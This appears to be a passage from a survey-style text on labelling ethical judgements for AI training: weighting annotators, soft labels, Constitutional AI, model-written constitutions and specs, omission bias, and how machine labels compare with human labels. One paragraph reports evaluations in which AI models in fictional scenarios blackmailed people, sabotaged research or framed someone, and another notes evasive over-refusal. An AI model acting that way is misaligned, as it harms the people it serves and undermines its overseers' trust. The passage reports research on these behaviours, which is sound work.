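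The strict annotator's confusion matrix raises the same difficulty. The 0.60 probability of calling an innocent act "wrong" might reflect careless reading or demanding standards, and the formula corrects for both in the same way. That makes sense when annotators are judging whether a tweet mentions fairness, but much less sense when they are judging how much people owe their friends.

Passonneau and Carpenter note that the method cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators consistently give wrong answers. It would likewise give a low accuracy score to a lone abolitionist on a panel of slaveholders.

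*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that reliability scores penalise dissent. It used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers, meaning people who answered without doing the task properly. One contained 123 people's AI safety ratings of 350 items, and the other contained 207 crowdworkers' opinions about their work. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with three common methods, including MACE, a probabilistic method related to Dawid–Skene, and removed those with the lowest scores. The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

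Most of the spammers gave answers that were statistically similar to everyone else's. The recognisable ones tended to repeat the same answer, and a spammer who always picks the most common answer could agree with the majority often enough to score higher than a thoughtful dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using other evidence that annotators took care, such as time spent on the task or test questions with undisputed answers. This seems the right approach for ethical labels, since a test question about torturing someone for fun could catch a careless annotator without penalising anyone for an unusual view about keeping promises.

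### Combining moral judgements from several models

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted reliability weighting to panels made up only of language models. They took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a neutral summary of each. Several models then rated how acceptable the conduct was, from 0 to 1, under each of five standards: justice, virtue, duty, utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences) and common sense.

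An EM algorithm estimated how each model typically rated conduct that the consensus classed as acceptable and conduct it classed as unacceptable. Models that separated the two more clearly had more influence on the consensus. In a panel of four models, GPT-4o-mini matched the consensus best on four of the five standards, perhaps partly because it had written the summaries. Meta's Llama 2 13B did worst on duty, with an agreement score of 38 out of 100. The researchers then adjusted how that model represented the term for duty-based ethics, which raised its score to 59.

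To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. It ended up closest to the consensus under simple averaging but had little influence under their method. This suggests the method can handle noise, but a model with a consistent minority view would behave differently from a random one. They also tried a panel of four Llama models, which agreed too little to form a useful consensus.

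Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as "coherence over correctness" and acknowledge that a view outside the consensus can still be plausible. Yet they chose a model to adjust because it agreed little with the others, and measured success by whether agreement rose. They did not compare the consensus with human verdicts, so their results do not show that consensus answers would make better training labels than one good model's answers.

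*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, did compare models with people, and found that debate made the models' choices match people's less closely. The study used dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Five models voted privately on 1,000 dilemmas and then debated any disagreements for up to five rounds. The researchers measured how strongly features such as age or species affected the models' choices and people's choices. The average gap between the two was 0.209 for the models' pooled private votes and 0.315 after debate.

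Debate raised the share of unanimous decisions from 36% to 95%, but it also replaced moderate preferences with simple rules such as always saving humans over animals. People also favoured humans over animals, but less absolutely. For gender and age, debate narrowed the gap between the panel's preferences and people's. One model, Alibaba's Qwen, had been closer to human preferences in its private votes than the pooled panel, with a gap of 0.111. These gaps measure distance from popular opinion, so a larger gap is not necessarily a moral mistake.

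### Soft labels

Developers can also keep the disagreement in the data by training on a soft label, which for the Saturday case is two-thirds "wrong". If p is the probability that the classifier gives to "wrong", training on the soft label maximises

(2/3) log p + (1/3) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p is two-thirds. Training on the majority label maximises log p alone, and so pushes p towards 1.

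Soft labels also work for preference pairs. If two of three annotators prefer the answer that tells the woman to apologise, the Bradley–Terry formula matches that split when that answer scores 0.69 higher than the other. A majority label sets no target gap, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators disagree systematically, the spread of their answers is a far better training target than any one person's vote. Bazaid and Zubiaga's results partially support this. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect label every comment in it as sexist or not. Labelling sexism is a detection task, though it depends heavily on social values. Training on soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but further from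 them on unanimous ones. Overall accuracy against the majority labels stayed about the same. The models still could not reliably flag the comments that people would dispute.

A soft label from only three annotators is also a crude estimate, since all three would agree a quarter of the time even if the public were evenly divided. Soft labels preserve careless answers as well as considered ones, so the organisers still need a way to check for careless ones.

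A soft label also does not record who disagreed or why. A probability of 0.5 could mean that half the annotators firmly condemned the woman and half firmly excused her, or that all of them found the case difficult and more or less guessed. A chatbot should probably respond differently to these two situations, but the label would be the same.

### Predicting each annotator or group

A model can instead learn to predict each annotator's label, which preserves the pattern of who disagrees with whom. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. The competition scored this task separately from predicting the overall spread of answers, but individual predictions can also be used to estimate that spread. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict individual annotators' labels, then combined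 the predictions into soft labels that performed competitively.

*Learning Moral Diversity* tested how well a classifier could predict each annotator's labels for the moral-foundation tweets described earlier. The researchers gave a standard text classifier an extra component that adjusts its output for each of the 23 annotators. The F1 score for predicting individual labels, which penalises both missed labels and false alarms, rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. The gains were larger for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness, on which the annotators had agreed more.

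Some improvement was to be expected, because a model that gives one answer per tweet cannot match both annotators when they disagree. A simpler version, which learned only how likely each annotator was to use each label, reached 66.8. Replacing these learned tendencies with counts of each annotator's past labels worked about as well. So part of the gain probably came from habits, such as a readiness to see moral content in any tweet, and the annotators' differences may be less profound than they look.

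The more detailed model did substantially worse than the standard classifier at predicting a single combined label. The researchers calculated its combined label by averaging its predictions for all 23 annotators, including predictions about topics that some of them had never labelled.

Predicting the views of groups needs less data per person, but someone has to define the groups. Demographic categories look unpromising because they explained little of the variation in harm ratings in *PluriHarms*. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how much they agree with one another. This could keep the two strict promise-keepers together as a recognisable minority, whereas the Dawid–Skene method would rate them as inaccurate.

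Most products still have to give the user one answer. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention jury learning, in which developers explicitly choose a panel of annotators and the model predicts that panel's verdict. Developers could then state whose judgement the answer represents and check whether a different panel would have excused the woman.

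## How machines label ethical judgements

Like human labelling, machine labelling starts from cases, instructions and a set of permitted answers. The instructions go into a prompt, the text that a language model receives before it produces an answer. A developer who finds a flaw in the instructions can change a sentence and relabel the whole dataset, which would usually be too expensive with crowdworkers. The choice of model also affects the labels, because a model's earlier training influences how it applies the instructions to every case.

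### From prompt to stored label

The developer first writes some principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging an answer. The prompt combines these with a case and tells the model how to reply. An invented prompt for the woman who broke her promise might read:

> Apply this principle: breaking a promise is wrong unless the person broke it to help someone in greater need. A woman had promised to help a friend move house. On the way she stopped to help a stranger whose car had broken down, and she never reached her friend. Was what she did (A) wrong or (B) not wrong? Reply with one letter.

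The output might be "B", which the developer stores as "not wrong". Developers who can see the model's probabilities can also store a soft label, which records a probability for each answer. Suppose the model assigns "A" ("wrong") a log-probability of −1.2 and "B" a log-probability of −0.4. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.67, with the remainder spread over other possible replies. Dividing each by their sum gives a soft label of 0.31 for "wrong" and 0.69 for "not wrong".

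These numbers can change if the two options swap places. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) therefore put every question to the model twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the reversed prompt gave "wrong" a probability of 0.45, the stored label would be 0.38. This label is only the model's average probability of answering "wrong" to these two prompts, not the share of people who would condemn the woman.

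Many developers also ask the model to reason before it answers. Lee and colleagues first prompted for an explanation, then added it to a second prompt that asked for the choice. Reasoning often improves the labels, but it makes the probabilities less informative, because once the explanation favours one option, the model almost always picks it.

Repeated sampling can recover some of the lost uncertainty. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different verdict. The developer runs the prompt several times and averages the results. Early evidence on whether this helps was mixed. Averaging five runs slightly improved accuracy in Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging made the labels agree less with people's. Averaging can reduce random variation, but it doesn't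 remove a bias in the model, because the bias will affect every run.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced training on AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had compared answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the new method, people still labelled helpfulness, but a model labelled harmlessness by following 16 written principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

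In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful named an app for the job. The researchers prompted the model to criticise its answer and then rewrite it, and the new version advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. They collected four successive revisions for each harmful request, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and trained a new model on the results.

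The new model then generated the preference pairs. Suppose it produces two answers to the wifi request. Both refuse, but the first calls the user a criminal and the second explains why hacking would wrong the neighbour. A separate feedback model receives the request, both answers and one of the 16 principles. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If the feedback model gives the second answer a probability of 0.9, that number becomes the label.

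A reward model learns from this label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score difference of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, so training moves the two scores towards that gap. The same reward model also learns from people's choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary requests. Its training data combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the labelling model with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. Since the reward model gives each answer only one score, the balance between the two kinds of data can affect how it weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. The reward model then guides the assistant's training in the usual way.

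When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the assistant trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities, which served as training labels, to between 0.4 and 0.6. Lowering a label from 0.99 to 0.6 reduces the target gap between the two answers' scores from 4.6 points to 0.41. The limit worked well in practice, but it made clear cases look almost as uncertain as difficult ones.

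Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison was not quite fair to the human labels, because the workers who supplied them had picked the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The workers who compared the finished assistants were instead told to prefer an answer that explained the assistant's objections. The assistant trained on human labels may therefore have scored worse partly because its labels followed an outdated instruction.

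Constitutional AI relied on people for more than the helpfulness labels. The researchers wrote the principles, in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests. People also noticed that, after too much training, some answers were overly harsh and others included "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whatever the user had asked. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and felt that this helped.

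### The early comparison with human feedback

Lee and colleagues tested AI and human labels on the same pairs, which Bai and colleagues did not do. They had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 label preference pairs that humans had already labelled. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a small version of PaLM 2. Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers, did not involve ethical judgements, and on those tasks human evaluators liked the two resulting models about equally.

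The third task was to give harmless answers in conversation. Evaluators rated 88% of answers as harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback, and 64% before either kind of training. The score did not measure helpfulness, so a model could have raised it by refusing more often. Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work.

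They also tested a shortcut in which the labelling model scored each new answer directly during training, without a separate reward model. The labelling model assigned a probability to every rating from 1 to 10, and the score was the average rating weighted by those probabilities. When the labelling model was the same size, people preferred the shortcut's summaries to the standard method's 60% of the time.

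### Rubrics and longer constitutions

Lambert reports that asking a model to explain its reasoning and then select an answer is now more common than comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B". *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems generative reward models, because they produce their judgements as text.

Developers also use rubrics written for individual prompts. For the woman's question about her friend, a rubric might award five points for recognising that she broke a promise and three for suggesting an apology, and deduct two for calling her a bad person. A model checks each item, and the total becomes the reward. This replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones, but a person or, often, a model still has to choose the items and their weights, which determine how much candour counts relative to kindness. In *OpenRubrics*,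 Liu, Xu and colleagues assembled a large collection of prompts and rubrics for training models to write rubrics and to score answers with them. Lambert reports gains from training on rubrics, but in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about ethics.

Written principles have also become more detailed. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, while *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also explains the reasons for them. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post introducing the document, Claude uses it to write conversations and responses for training and to rank possible responses. The rankings serve much the same purpose as the harmlessness labels of 2022, but the model now also writes many of the training examples.

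*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic makes one such dataset, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. The researchers divide the constitution into sections and generate scenarios. Claude drafts the user's request, improves it, and writes a response under instructions to follow the constitution. It then rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the response to fit that section better.

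The researchers tested the data by training Claude Sonnet 4 on it and placing the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models trained on the full dataset misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% when the data had not gone through the final rewrite.

A related experiment suggests that training works better when examples explain the reasons for good behaviour as well as showing it. The researchers generated about 10,000 examples of an AI system facing temptations like those in the tests, and used a model to keep only those in which the system behaved well. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they generated the examples with extra instructions encouraging ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. Both sets showed good behaviour,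 but the second more often explained the reasons for it. The tests measure how Claude behaves in invented situations, not whether its ethical advice is right.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT wants its models to behave, and the company is training them to follow it. OpenAI describes its grading procedure most fully for an evaluation, which it does not present as a source of training labels. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used the model GPT-5 Thinking to grade answers to 596 prompts. The model received the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, and gave a score from 1 to 7 with a reason. The researchers had it grade each answer five times, took the middle score, and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. An answer with scores of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 would therefore pass, although two of the five runs would have failed it.

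Models helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. The team also wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the rubric led to the same verdict. When the verdicts differed, they investigated whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong.

GPT-5 Thinking scored highest of the models tested, with 89%, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, and Lambert cites research showing that models tend to rate their own answers higher. This bias might explain part of its small lead.

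### Who chooses the principles

A model that applies the principles perfectly will still produce bad labels if the principles are bad. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that greater intelligence will not solve this problem, because it cannot determine which trade-offs between values to make. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on its constitution. Both companies make the final decision themselves.

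For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also asked about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of a series of value-laden prompts and explain their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

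The researchers then turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. One was mostly automated using a model, and in the other a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this, but it could handle far more responses. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed some and rejected others.

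This gave the public limited influence. Participants had to be able to read English, and they saw prompts the company had selected. They never read the whole Model Spec, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals reflected their views.

The public can also write the criteria for individual answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked participants in the same study to suggest criteria and rate their importance from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After models had removed unclear or irrelevant suggestions, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

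average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

A criterion that one person rates at 6 therefore adds 6 points, and one that 16 people rate at 6 on average adds 12. Criteria rated by more people count for more, but their weight grows more slowly than the number of raters. The answer's final score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

Some of the criteria conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which includes neither request. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants, so it can lose minority opinions, as a majority label can. In a follow-up study, people preferred the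 higher-scoring of two answers just over 60% of the time.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, propose generating whole constitutions from people's values and the reasons they give for their preferences.

### Cost, consistency and exposure to harm

The most obvious advantage of machine labelling is its price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those rates, relabelling the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 with people and less than $2,000 with a model. Model graders that reason at length or consult a long document will cost more than those that answer with a single letter, though probably still much less than people.

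Machine labelling is cheap enough that researchers can revise the principles and label the data again. If Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers by mistake, the researchers would have had to hire people to redo the comparisons, whereas a model could redo them using a rewritten principle.

Machine labelling also reduces the amount of distressing text people have to read, but doesn't eliminate it. In Constitutional AI, crowdworkers still wrote many of the harmful requests, and others tested the finished assistants.

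A model does not get tired, and can apply the same instructions to the last case as to the first. This consistency is valuable only if the labels are good. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have more random error and less bias than machine-made data. Each worker on Social Chemistry wrote about 0.7% of its rules on average, so one person's odd view of promises could do only limited damage. If a single model labels a whole dataset, a bias in how it judges promises can affect every case about them, and the reward model will learn that bias as a reliable pattern.

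### Wording, order and inherited values

Small changes to the prompt can change the labels. When Lee and colleagues tested different prompts for comparing summaries, adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions reduced the model's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%. For judgements of harmlessness, adding two examples slightly improved agreement. They also found that the order of the answers affected smaller models more than larger ones.

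Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as minor as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the results. A labelling project that uses only one format has the same problem, because its data cannot show whether another format would have reversed some of the verdicts.

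Earlier training also affects how models interpret principles. OpenAI acknowledges that the model it used to rank answers had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an existing reward model to select examples of good behaviour. Training on its selection worked even worse than training on another model's, which they attribute to the reward model being poor at judging appropriate behaviour in those situations. Mistakes in one generation of labels can therefore affect which data is chosen for the next.

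Some inherited leanings concern which people a model favours. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on ethical dilemmas involving protected attributes, in 50,400 trials. All nine showed significant biases, which varied with the type of model and the dilemma. Models with publicly available weights showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups. Switching models could therefore change which people the labels favour.

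### A preference for inaction

People often judge causing harm more severely than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and some models show it more strongly than people do. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in two studies. According to the preprint, the first study gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants.

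The second study, with 490 participants, confirmed the result and found another bias. Unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "no" mean the opposite action. Cheung and colleagues distinguish this from omission bias. In the Saturday case, such a model might answer "no" both to "Should she stop for the stranger?" and to "Should she drive past?"

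For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can end an injured deer's suffering by killing it. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model must decide whether to give it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless someone intervenes, and the model must decide whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because it leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. The researchers count this as omission bias, and count "yes" to both as action bias.

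The results for 218 pairs were as follows.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
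| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The number after each of the first six names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In all three families, the larger model had less omission bias. The test did not include today's strongest models, which may do better.

The percentages also overstate how often the problem would arise in an ordinary set of dilemmas. The researchers had a model answer each scenario from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only the scenarios on which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones. The higher figure is still relevant, because contested cases are the ones on which a labelling project most needs careful judgement.

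Another limitation of the design is that "no" always means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Given what Cheung and colleagues found, some of the measured omission bias may be a preference for the word "no". Adding versions in which "yes" means inaction would help separate the two.

The models showed less omission bias and answered more consistently when prompts encouraged them to consider moral principles first. But Lee, Song and colleagues warn that action bias can rise as omission bias falls. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias of the eight models and by far the highest action bias, so developers should measure both.

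A developer can test training labels the same way, by asking about each case in both versions. If GPT-4o mini labelled these 218 dilemmas, the two answers would contradict each other in about 47% of pairs. A dataset with only one version of each dilemma would not show these contradictions, and a model trained on it could learn that doing nothing is usually the ethical choice.

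## How machine labels compare with human labels

Faults such as omission bias count against machine labels only if people would have done better. People did better on that test, but they also overlook things, get tired and disagree with one another, so the comparison can vary by task. A model might detect an appeal to fairness in a tweet more reliably than a typical annotator but be poor at judging whether a woman who broke a promise did wrong.

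### Detecting moral values in text

The largest of these comparisons concerns detection. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska tested three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and extracts from news articles. These texts already had over 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. For each text, the models answered "true" or "false" for each of five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity).

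The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators for accuracy. On average they missed 19.4% of the moral content, while people missed 52.7%. But the models marked a moral foundation as present in 16.1% of the texts that didn't express it, compared with 10.1% for people.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common the value is. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 texts.

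| Texts that express the value | Mistakes by a person | Mistakes by a model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 158 missed + 71 false alarms = 229 | 58 missed + 113 false alarms = 171 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 26 missed + 96 false alarms = 122 | 10 missed + 153 false alarms = 163 |

At these rates, the model makes fewer mistakes overall than the person if more than about 15% of the texts express the value. If the value is rarer, the person makes fewer mistakes, although the model still finds more of the texts that express it.

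The models did less well at deciding whether a text had any moral content. On tweets they ranked near the middle of the annotators, and on Reddit comments two of the three ranked below all six human coders. False alarms probably explain this, because a single wrong "true" among the five answers marks a neutral text as moral. Not every model did well on the separate foundations either. GPT-5 mini, whose results cover only the news extracts, ranked near the middle on authority, loyalty and sanctity.

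### How the true labels affect the result

Nobody knew which texts really expressed each value, so Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels with a variant of the Dawid–Skene method. They included the model as one more annotator, so its own answers helped to determine the estimated labels used to score it. The effect could be large for the news extracts, which had only about 1.3 human annotations each. If one crowdworker and one model disagree about an extract, and the model's estimated reliability is higher, the estimated label will usually match the model's answer and the crowdworker's will count as a mistake. Tweets and Reddit comments had between three and four human annotations each, so the model had less influence there.

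*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), a slightly earlier paper by the same two researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used the same collections of tweets and Reddit comments, but counted a text as expressing a value if any annotator had marked it. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 64.6% of the tweets that expressed sanctity, compared with 7.8% when the researchers estimated the true labels statistically. A more elaborate prompt cut the 64.6% to 41.7%, so prompting might explain part of the difference, but how the true labels were defined probably explains more. If one annotator in four sees an appeal to sanctity, the tweet counts as expressing sanctity under the "any annotator" rule, while the statistical method may treat that label as the annotator's error.

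Neither rule is neutral, so the claim that models beat most annotators holds only for a particular way of settling disagreements.

*The Moral Gap* also included a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on labelled examples. It missed only 26.2% of the sanctity tweets, but it had an advantage because it learned from the same annotators under the same rule. When the researchers trained it on Reddit comments and tested it on tweets, its F1 score for fairness fell from 78 to 63 out of 100, below Claude Sonnet 4's 67. A specially trained model looks like the better tool when a project already has plenty of human labels for the same kind of text.

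### What people miss and what models over-read

Some evidence that doesn't depend on the statistical method suggests that people overlook moral content. Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert check posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert agreed with the model in most cases. In one post, the writer asked whether President Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator had marked it as moral, while Claude had marked care, fairness and authority. Because the expert checked only posts where the model had found more, the results don't show how often models find moral content that isn't there in ordinary posts.

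*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) found similar omissions without comparing human labels with a model's. The study looked for moralisations in German texts, which are passages that invoke a moral value to support a demand. A passage that mentions child poverty while calling for politicians to be held to account is a moralisation, but a neutral description of research on child poverty isn't. Two trained annotators classified each passage, with a kappa of 0.71, which is high for a task of this kind. Three experts then rechecked the test-set passages labelled neutral and found 278 more moralisations, which the high kappa had not revealed. After this review, moralisations made up 45% of the test set, compared with 18% of the passages that the experts had not rechecked.

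The models in this project labelled too many passages as moralising. Of 150 passages, two student assistants labelled 23% to 24% as moralising, three experts averaged 38%, and five models averaged 59%. The models often labelled neutral reports as moralising because they contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility". When the models missed a moralisation, it was usually because the demand was only implied.

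The experts agreed with one another more than the students or the models did. This is limited evidence of good judgement, because the experts included the project's leader and had all worked with the project's definition for over a year. The models improved when they had a fuller definition. With detailed steps instead of a minimal prompt, the F1 score of Cohere's model rose from 55 to 77. Worked examples and requests for an explanation gave no consistent benefit.

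Models have quickly become better at detecting moral values in text. In *EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024), five people labelled the moral opinions that news articles expressed about events. When they sorted events into ten moral categories, the average kappa between two people was 0.72, while GPT-4's average kappa with them was 0.55. A leading model now seems at least as good as a typical trained annotator at spotting a named moral value, provided the project can tolerate extra false alarms. This skill is still limited, because a model can correctly mark a tweet as an appeal to sanctity without judging whether the appeal is a good one.

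### Matching people's verdicts

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly, using 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 for each of its five areas: everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. They chose items whose answers seemed to depend on moral considerations and not just on common sense. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item and gave reasons, as did seven models.

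The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the majority of three people varies less than one person's answer. They still suggest that a frontier model's labels match human labels about as often as another annotator's would. The models may also have been trained on the ETHICS items with their original labels, since the items have been public since 2020.

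Agreement was below average in some areas. Claude matched the human majority on 94% of the items about duties and excuses but on 82% of those about justice, and two of the open models matched it on only 73% of the justice items. In one justice item, a person claims to deserve good publicity from a customer because they sold him a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the frontier models didn't. Neither answer is clearly a mistake, since the annotators all came from a broadly Central European background and people elsewhere might have sided with the models.

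Most of these items had a fairly clear majority. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when people are divided. They collected 1,618 dilemmas, with an average of 32 human judgements each, from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had a model rewrite the dilemmas and kept only those that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then prompted each model once for every human judgement and compared how often people and models called the conduct acceptable.

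The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly all the people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave one dominant verdict, usually "acceptable", where people were split. Combining the models into a panel reduced the gap only to about 30 points.

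These results suggest that soft labels made by sampling a model repeatedly may understate how much people disagree. Even if half the public would condemn the woman who stopped for the stranger, a model might excuse her in 28 of 32 runs, and the question would look nearly settled in the data. Russo and colleagues' human figures are also biased, because Reddit users choose which posts to comment on and can read one another's comments first.

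### When the model wrote the answer key

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) seems to show a model doing better than people. Annotators read the opening steps of a plan and predicted whether it would end in something unethical. In one plan, a university publishes its admissions criteria, adjusts their weights, and discusses how well applicants would fit with particular staff. Each step looks innocent, but together they could be preparation for choosing favoured candidates. Agreement among the human annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.464. Including GPT-5-mini's labels raised it to 0.624.

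The researchers took the higher figure as support for the model's labels. However, GPT-5-mini had written the plans and given half of them a hidden unethical aim, so its labels were more like an answer key than judgements. People who make occasional independent mistakes will agree with an answer key more than with one another. If two people each match it 90% of the time, they will agree with each other only 82% of the time. The researchers also excluded annotators whose answers matched the key very poorly, which would tend to raise agreement with it.

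The prediction task allows a fairer comparison, because the model saw only the opening steps, as people did. GPT-5-mini's F1 score was 85 out of 100, slightly below the 91 that the remaining annotators scored on a sample of the plans, even though the model had written the plans.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Two annotators can agree that the woman did wrong and give different reasons. To measure this, Machidon and colleagues had annotators choose from ten moral principles, including preventing harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. Annotators could choose more than one, so the researchers compared their choices using Jaccard overlap:

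overlap = number of principles both annotators chose / number of principles at least one of them chose.

Suppose a person says the woman did wrong because she broke a promise and showed her friend a lack of respect, and a model says she did wrong because she caused harm and showed a lack of respect. Their verdicts match, but they share only one of the three principles they cite between them, so the overlap is 0.33. The overlap ranges from 0, when they share no principles, to 1, when they choose exactly the same ones.

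The average overlaps were as follows.

| Type of case | Among people | Between people and models | Among frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

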